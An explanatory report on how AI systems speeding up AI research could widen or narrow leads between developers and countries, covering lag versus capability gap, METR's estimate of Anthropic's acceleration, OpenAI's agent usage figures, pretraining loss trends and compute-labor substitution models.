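# How AI-driven research speed-up could change the relative leads of competing AI developers and countries

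## What is a lead in AI, and how can faster research change it?

AI developers now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments, produce training data and grade results, and each new generation takes on tasks that previously needed a person. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with researchers from AI companies, government and universities, found that the practice was already widespread at the leading companies and growing. If this use of AI makes research faster, it may also change the gaps between competing developers and between their countries.

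In the simplest case, one developer has the most capable AI and another is some months behind. Both use their AI for AI research. The leader's better model is probably also a better research assistant, which could widen the lead. But the follower can study what the leader releases and skip the dead ends, which could narrow it. Which effect is larger depends on what research needs besides a good model. The answer also depends on what "ahead" means, since common measures of a lead can give opposite results.

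### What it takes to make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems of its time. The developer first trains a neural network to predict text in a very large training run. The biggest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Next, in post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of task. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on the same report. The developer may then add software around the model ("scaffolding") that lets it use tools or work as an agent.

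Most of the research happens before the big training run or alongside it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month. The big run uses most of the developer's compute (the computing power of its AI chips), and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller ones in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well get larger tests, and the best end up in the big run. Experiment compute is the compute used to test ideas, as distinct from the compute used for final training runs and for serving customers.

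Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a developer can get a better model. It can use more compute and data, or it can improve its software in the broad sense, which includes the network's design, the training method, the choice of data, and the scaffolding. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let the same compute yield a more capable model, has been fast even with humans doing the research. By one estimate that Forethought cites, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

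The research itself draws on five inputs:

- Compute, for experiments, for training, and for running the AI systems that help with the research.
- Human researchers. Toner and colleagues divide their work into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments deserve compute, and engineers' tasks, such as writing the code and keeping a run from crashing.
- AI systems acting as researchers. At the time of the workshop, in July 2025, they were most useful for engineering. Staff often get a new model before the public does. A developer's own use of its models, released or not, is internal deployment.
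- Data and training environments. An environment is a practice task, or a set of them, in which a model acts and receives a score. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made himself.
- Knowledge of what works, including which promising ideas failed.

The last input is hard to see from outside, but developers treat it as valuable. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI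 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping its secrets, but the redactions would make little sense unless it thought rivals could use the removed material.

Unlike the other inputs on the list, AI systems are also what the research produces. A better model does more of the research, which yields a still better model. The other inputs limit the strength of this loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI that made coding about a hundred times faster would make algorithmic progress only about five times faster, since researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run.

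### The competitors

The leading developers are American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. From 2023 through 2025, every model that topped the research group Epoch AI's index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM).

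*Open Language Models*, a lecture by Lambert (2026), includes all four Chinese companies among the open-weight developers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amazon and Nvidia also release open weights, and some Chinese models are available only as a paid service, so "open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

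Governments take part as well. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on data centers renting computing capacity to Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Governments also run institutes that test models, including those from rival countries. So nearly everyone who publishes a figure on who is ahead, and by how much, has some stake in the answer.

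### Lag and gap

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, 29 days before December 3, but any lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases something new. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

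The capability gap is the difference in what the two actors' best systems can do at the same moment, on a stated scale. On that December day the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the gap was 31 points. The choice of scale matters a good deal. In November, Tom's Hardware compared the same two models on a different index from the same firm and reported scores of 65 and 47. The follower had 72% of the leader's score on that index, compared with 92% on the December one. Neither percentage means much, because a score of zero on such an index doesn't represent zero ability.

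The scale used by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, is easier to interpret because it comes from a statistical model in which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. In its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave DeepSeek's model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the calendar lag at about eight months, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied about two. Both parties have an interest in the result, but CAISI's figure is harder to bias because it fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public.

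Comparing lag and gap requires a common unit. A month of progress is the progress made in one month at the pace before AI sped up research. Research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses than it would without AI doing research work. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, a speed-up of five means that one week of work with AI equals five weeks without it.

Their version counts only algorithmic progress, with compute held roughly fixed. METR (2025) instead asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it. The choice of measure can change the size of the speed-up a lot. If half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more chips, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress raises the overall pace by only 50%. A developer's pace can also rise because it bought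 more chips or hired more people, and that part of the increase is not research speed-up.

### Why lag and gap can disagree

CAISI's figure for the follower's lag is eight months. Before the speed-up, both developers make one month of progress per month, so the follower is also eight months of progress behind. If the follower starts at 0 and the leader at 8, and the leader then doubles its pace, the leader adds 24 months of progress in a year and reaches 32. The gap at that point depends on how much progress the follower has made over the same year.

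Suppose the follower keeps copying the leader and always has what the leader had eight months earlier. Its pace also doubles, but eight months after the leader's, because it first has to cover the stretch that the leader covered at the old speed. After a year, the follower is where the leader was in month four, at 16 months of progress. The lag is still eight months, but the gap has grown to 16 months of progress.

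If both instead double their pace on the same day, the follower reaches 24 and the gap is still 8 months of progress at the old pace. But the leader now makes that much progress in four months, so the lag falls from eight months to four. Journalists would report that the follower had halved the lead, although the gap in progress between the two systems hasn't changed.

If only the leader speeds up, the follower reaches 12 and the gap is 20. The leader passed 12 in month two, so the lag is ten months. The gap has grown by 150% and the lag by 25%.

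| After one year | Leader | Follower | Gap (months of progress) | Calendar lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower copies after 8 months | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Both double at once | 32 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Only the leader doubles | 32 | 12 | 20 | 10 |

The lag also takes time to change. When only the leader speeds up, the lag stays at exactly eight months for the first eight months, while the gap doubles from 8 to 16 months of progress. During that time, nobody could distinguish this follower from one that copies the leader on an eight-month delay, because their positions are identical. Their positions differ only after that, and by the end of the second year the copier is still 16 months of progress behind the leader, while the follower that never sped up is 32 months behind.

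The gap, in months of progress, equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average pace during the lag. A shorter lag therefore means a smaller gap only if the leader's pace has risen by a smaller factor than the lag has shrunk. In *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 review of an earlier Moonshot model, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the model's lag, "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

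Recent figures allow a rough estimate of how the gap in progress has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Multiplying the midpoint of the later lag, 5.5 months, by 1.9 gives a gap of about ten and a half months of progress at the earlier pace, up from eight. So the gap may well have widened while the lag shrank. At the low end of METR's interval, however, the gap barely changed. The calculation also combines one company's pace, including its unreleased models,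 with a lag that the institute measured against released models. I would treat the result as weak evidence that the gap widened, and not as a measure of how much.

A single number for a lag or gap also hides differences between skills. In November 2026, Raschka's general measure showed open-weight models two to three months behind, but Barry found a lag of six to seven months on cyber in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

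### Wider, overtaken or out of reach

People use "losing the lead" and "locking in the lead" loosely, and at least three different outcomes hide behind the phrases.

One possible result is a wider gap between the leader and the follower. This happens in the leader-only case above, and also when the follower copies the leader at a fixed delay. The order of the competitors stays the same, and the follower keeps improving, possibly faster than it ever has.

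Faster research can also change who is first, if the follower progresses faster than the leader for long enough. If the gap is 8 months of progress at the old pace and the leader now moves at twice that pace, a follower moving at two and a half times that pace needs 16 months to catch up. A follower that only copies can make its lag very short but can't pass the leader. Who is first, like the size of the gap, also depends on the scale used. The Decoder reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark on which some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. If the companies that trade places are all American, the order of countries doesn't change.

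The third outcome is an irreversible lead, which the follower can no longer close whatever it does. Measuring today's gap cannot show whether a lead is irreversible, because that depends on what both sides will be able to do later. A follower that is 32 months of progress behind would still catch up in 16 months if it somehow reached four times the old pace while the leader stayed at two. A small gap could become permanent if the leader used its advantage to cut the follower off from chips or knowledge. An article in Lawfare questions whether AI is a race that can be won at all, because the competition has no finish line and knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. That argument is strongest while leaders keep releasing models for others to study. Toner and colleagues point out that faster research may widen the gap between the systems inside AI companies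 and those the public can use, and a follower can learn much less from a model it has no access to.

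## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff use models that outsiders often can't use yet. Some of it is about activity, such as how much code people produce or how long AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) run each day, and some is about how fast the resulting models improve. Activity has risen much more than the pace of improvement. Anthropic employees estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but the best outside estimate is that the company's models improve about twice as fast as they used to.

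### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The outside estimate comes from METR's assessment of November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR's list of what it could examine, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on agents, and documents on research that models had contributed autonomously.

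Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though the companies it works with give it access and free tokens. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, while its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

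METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. METR's figure of 1.9 means that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This ratio doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but it does assume that a point represents the same gain in capability at the top of the scale as lower down.

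The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one way of doing the calculation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices. METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about messier work, where results are harder to score. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

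When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The writer Ramez Naam offers a third explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Similarly, METR lists an unusually slow pace between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its figure could be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A company that catches up with the frontier must improve faster than its rivals for a while, and it could do so without help from AI.

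### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and calls the number very uncertain. It thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

The guess makes it possible to estimate the research speed-up itself. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would move at 1.2 without AI. The research speed-up is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for a total acceleration of 1.3, and 2.1 for a total acceleration of 3. These figures are somewhat too low because they treat the old pace as free of AI help, although staff already used AI for coding in 2025.

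METR, which had Anthropic's data on training compute, wrote that it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster pace. This counts against the most obvious rival explanation, that Anthropic trained on more chips. Training compute had already been growing steadily for years, and that growth was part of the old pace, so compute could explain a faster pace only if its own growth had sped up.

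That leaves other things money can buy, including more staff, experiment compute and hours of AI agent work. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish AI's share. Their finding and METR's 80% may conflict less than they seem to, because running thousands of AI agents is a large expense, and an economist can count as spending what METR counts as AI. The difference matters to a follower, which needs a comparable model if the speed-up comes from the quality of the leader's model, but needs the chips to run agents if it comes from the amount of agent work.

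METR also looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that might stop the acceleration within twelve months. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but its view of the limits changed several times as new information came in, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to Mowshowitz.

### What Anthropic removed, and its own estimates

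METR gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know the broad subjects of the redacted evidence but have to rely on METR's account of what it implies. Even the full report might not settle the matter. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

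The differences between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report show why access matters. In the public version, released in August 2026, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2x, and it called a figure above 2x plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both versions and adds that METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97x and 2x is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July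 models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose as it measured newer models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by including unreleased models, so an observer who could measure only public models would have underestimated the speed-up. The Indian Express reported that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

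### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave the twelvefold figure as an average in interviews and informal Slack polls. It was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speed-up does not translate into an equal speed-up for the company.

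Much of the difference arises because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next, which AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time. This makes it about 1.8 times faster overall, and it would be only twice as fast even if AI did its half instantly.

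Counts of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity over quality. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers will also write code they would once have done without.

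People outside the leading companies report smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because the staff had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

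*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, converts productivity to progress more carefully. It counts labor as accelerated fourfold only if the AI tools are worth as much to the company as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI help. The author doubted that Anthropic had reached that level with its Mythos model, but guessed that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if it had. By that conversion, METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed would require labor to be accelerated more than fourfold, so either the estimate looks high or the conversion looks too cautious.

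### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic on what its agents do. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to early figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. In June, agents had still worked less time than people. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that staff had also gained compute in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

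The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, adds estimates of how often agents succeed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differ greatly between kinds of work:

| Task given to an agent at OpenAI | Estimated success without help |
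|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

An agent with a low rate can still be useful because a researcher can repair a partial result, but the researcher has to stay involved in the task. The trend is also hard to interpret from the two endpoints because, as OpenAI warns, staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. The true improvement is larger than the figures show if staff now hand over harder work, and smaller if they have learned which requests to avoid.

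Use of AI agents at OpenAI has grown faster than the agents' success. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used about $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The top 10% of users used $23,000 or more. OpenAI itself pays only what it costs to run the models, but a rival without a comparable model would have to pay something like the list price for the same amount of help.

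OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A team that is indifferent between losing its agents and losing 40% of its people is treating the agents as if they multiplied each person's work by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. By the same reasoning, the answer about compute implies a factor of about 1.4. Both are much lower than the figure from Anthropic's Slack polls, perhaps because the question made people consider a trade-off, though only a hypothetical one. Neither factor translates directly into faster progress, since a team with 1.7 times the staff and the same chips would run short of compute for experiments.

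People still supply most of the main ideas. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, staff said they had worked out some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas.

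OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller increase in the pace of model improvement than METR found at Anthropic. iXBT reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison probably understates any acceleration, because Epoch's period includes the recent months and its estimate isn't limited to OpenAI. But it doesn't support the idea that every leading company has doubled its pace.

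### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Other OpenAI data point to a sharp acceleration. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, measures how well the company's base models (models before post-training) predict OpenAI code they have not seen.

A model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possibility. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

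L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both L and perplexity.

Researchers have found that loss falls with training compute C roughly as L = E + A/C^α, where E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove and A and α are constants. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so the absolute improvement shrinks each time. If compute grows at a steady rate, the decline in loss should therefore slow. But METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

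The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far better in use, but nearly all of that progress came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pretraining loss does not capture these gains. The steep decline began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2 to a further internal model. OpenAI has therefore sped up greatly in one part of model-building where it had been making almost no progress, and its overall progress may have sped up much less.

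The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the published record may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict. Without a correction, the older models would then look too good and the improvement between 2022 and 2025 too small, which would inflate the factor of seven. OpenAI also admits that the sample of unseen text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

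Larger models, better data and new ideas from people or AI all lower the loss, so even a perfect measurement of it wouldn't show which of them caused an improvement. OpenAI publishes the record because it proposes using it as a basis for limits on how fast the frontier moves. It acknowledged one drawback, which is that competitors now have a clearer picture of where it stands.

### Reasons to doubt a general speed-up

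AI capability scores can start rising faster without automation of research. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data, some straight and some bending upward, and checking which best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Human researchers developed the new training method behind those models. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September, so the new method could explain part of the difference between the old and new pace.

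A single large model can also distort a short series. Suppose a company normally gains 12 points a year, but one year it trains an unusually large model that adds a one-time 6 points. It gains 18 points that year, 1.5 times its usual pace, but only 12 the next year unless it can repeat the jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in early 2026, could be such a case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's usual progress in two months with this model, and raises the question of whether the jump was temporary or the start of a faster trend.

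Mowshowitz concedes that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising at the faster rate. The unreleased models are the best evidence against a one-time jump, but there are only a few of them, they cover a few months, and outsiders can't test them.

Naam raises a different objection, that progress on benchmarks exaggerates progress in real research. From OpenAI's and Google's data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Much of that difference may come from how people estimate task length, because an expert inside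 a company can finish a task much faster than the generally skilled programmer whose time the benchmark uses. But this was expected to make at most about a tenfold difference, so it doesn't explain the whole gap.

Naam's figures show that agents are less reliable than benchmarks suggest, but research could still have sped up, because an assistant that fails often can save time if people can check its work quickly. He also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted, which is more relevant to the speed-up. If that slower growth continues, AI will take longer to progress from assistant to independent researcher than the index scores imply.

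### What would make developers comparable

To tell whether faster research widens a lead, we need to know the speed-up for both the leader and the follower. Anthropic has allowed an outside estimate but withheld most of the evidence. OpenAI has published success rates, usage and loss. When Google released its Gemini Argon model, it gave success rates by task length similar to OpenAI's, but according to Naam they cover only one period, so they cannot show a trend. None of these internal figures covers a Chinese developer. The pace of Chinese companies is visible in the models they release, but a faster pace could come from AI doing research, from more chips or from copying.

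The existing figures are also measured differently, so 1.9 for one company shouldn't be compared with 1.17 for another. METR's ratio for Anthropic uses a baseline from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's yearly gain in points uses a different version of the index, and an "agent-workday" means eight hours of continuous running, regardless of how much the agent gets done.

Outsiders can measure part of the difference. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder explains in *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement on a given research problem. To find it, METR compares how much improvement each gets per dollar, counting wages, the cost of running the agent and the compute for experiments. Agents tend to be cheaper for small improvements and to fall behind as the budget grows.

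METR ran this test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest is narrow, and its volunteers had already found the easy improvements. Anyone could run the same test on a Chinese open-weight model, but outsiders can't run it on a model that a company keeps to itself.

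Comparing AI's effect on research across companies would require them to report figures on a common basis. One useful figure would be the share of research spending that goes to chips and AI systems instead of salaries. A rise in that share would show machines taking over work, and it would be hard to inflate by writing more code. Records of how researchers divide their time would show which tasks still need people. A company could also give similar teams different access to AI and measure how far each gets with the same compute. OpenAI wants reporting on AI-driven research to be compulsory. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Companies could publish shares of spending and time without revealing their research methods, but rivals would still learn how far each company had automated its research.

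## Does automated research reward computing power more than human research does?

In principle, automated research rewards computing power more than human research does, because AI researchers run on chips. A developer that wants more human researchers has to hire them, and owning more chips doesn't make that much easier. Once AI does the research, a developer with more compute has more labor as well as more capacity for experiments. How far this widens a lead depends on how well labor can make up for a shortage of compute, which nobody has measured reliably.

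Research labor has already begun to use the same chips as experiments. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share therefore can't have started above 1%. OpenAI doesn't give the current share, and it warns that such figures don't measure research progress.

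### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Two developers have staffs of the same size and equally good models, but the leader has ten times the compute. Suppose research output is the square root of compute times labor:

research output = √(compute × labor)

If the follower has 1 unit each of chips and people, it produces √(1 × 1) = 1 unit of research. The leader has ten times the chips but no more people to use them, so it produces only √(10 × 1), or about 3.2 units.

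If AI systems do all the labor and both developers spend the same fraction of their chips on running them, the leader has ten times the labor as well as ten times the compute for experiments. It then produces √(10 × 10) = 10 times as much as the follower, up from 3.2 times, even though neither developer has more chips than before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the same possibility, that companies able to run more of the best AI researchers could pull further ahead even if the ratio of compute stays fixed.

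Automating research increases the leader's advantage most when the follower has made up for having fewer chips by employing more people. A follower with ten times the leader's staff and a tenth of its compute produces the same amount of research as the leader. When AI does all the labor, the larger staff no longer matters, and the leader produces ten times as much as the follower.

The example assumes that ten times the research output means ten times the progress. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. If duplication means that progress grows only with the square root of research output, automation still widens the lead, but by less, raising the leader's advantage from 1.8 with human labor to 3.2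 with AI labor.

### When one input is scarce

Under the square-root formula, extra compute can partly substitute for missing labor. In the opposite extreme case, where research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions, the scarcer one alone determines output. Suppose each researcher can use one unit of compute and both developers employ 1,000 researchers.

If the follower has 2,000 units of compute, the leader has 20,000, and each has 1,000 human researchers, the shortage of labor limits research at both. They produce the same amount, and the leader's extra chips sit idle. AI researchers can use the idle chips, which raises the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's from 1 to 10.

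If the follower has 50 units of experiment compute and the leader has 500, compute is scarce at both and most of their staff are waiting for it, so the leader is already ahead by 10 to 1. Automation would leave that ratio unchanged because additional AI researchers would also have to wait for compute.

The leader and the follower can also be short of different things. Suppose the follower has 500 units of computing power and the leader has 5,000. The follower is short of chips and produces 500 units of research, while the leader is short of people and produces 1,000, or 2 times as much. Automation removes the leader's shortage of people, so it then produces 10 times as much as the follower.

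All these examples end at 10 because, if doubling both inputs doubles output, ten times both inputs gives ten times the output, whatever formula combines them. The formula does affect the leader's starting advantage. Automation therefore adds to a lead the part of the compute advantage that a shortage of people now holds back.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. When σ is 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. The square-root formula has a σ of 1. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having very little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually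 limits output no matter how much there is of the other.

The usual formula with a constant elasticity is

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. With γ at one half and the same two developers, it gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Leader's advantage with equal human staff | Leader's advantage when AI does all the labor |
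|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0, labor scarce | 1 | 10 |
| 0, compute scarce | 10 | 10 |

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer the elasticity from how much compute and labor AI companies had bought. They used 27 company-year observations, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a line relating the logarithm of the compute-to-labor ratio to the logarithm of the wage-to-compute price ratio. The slope of that line is σ.

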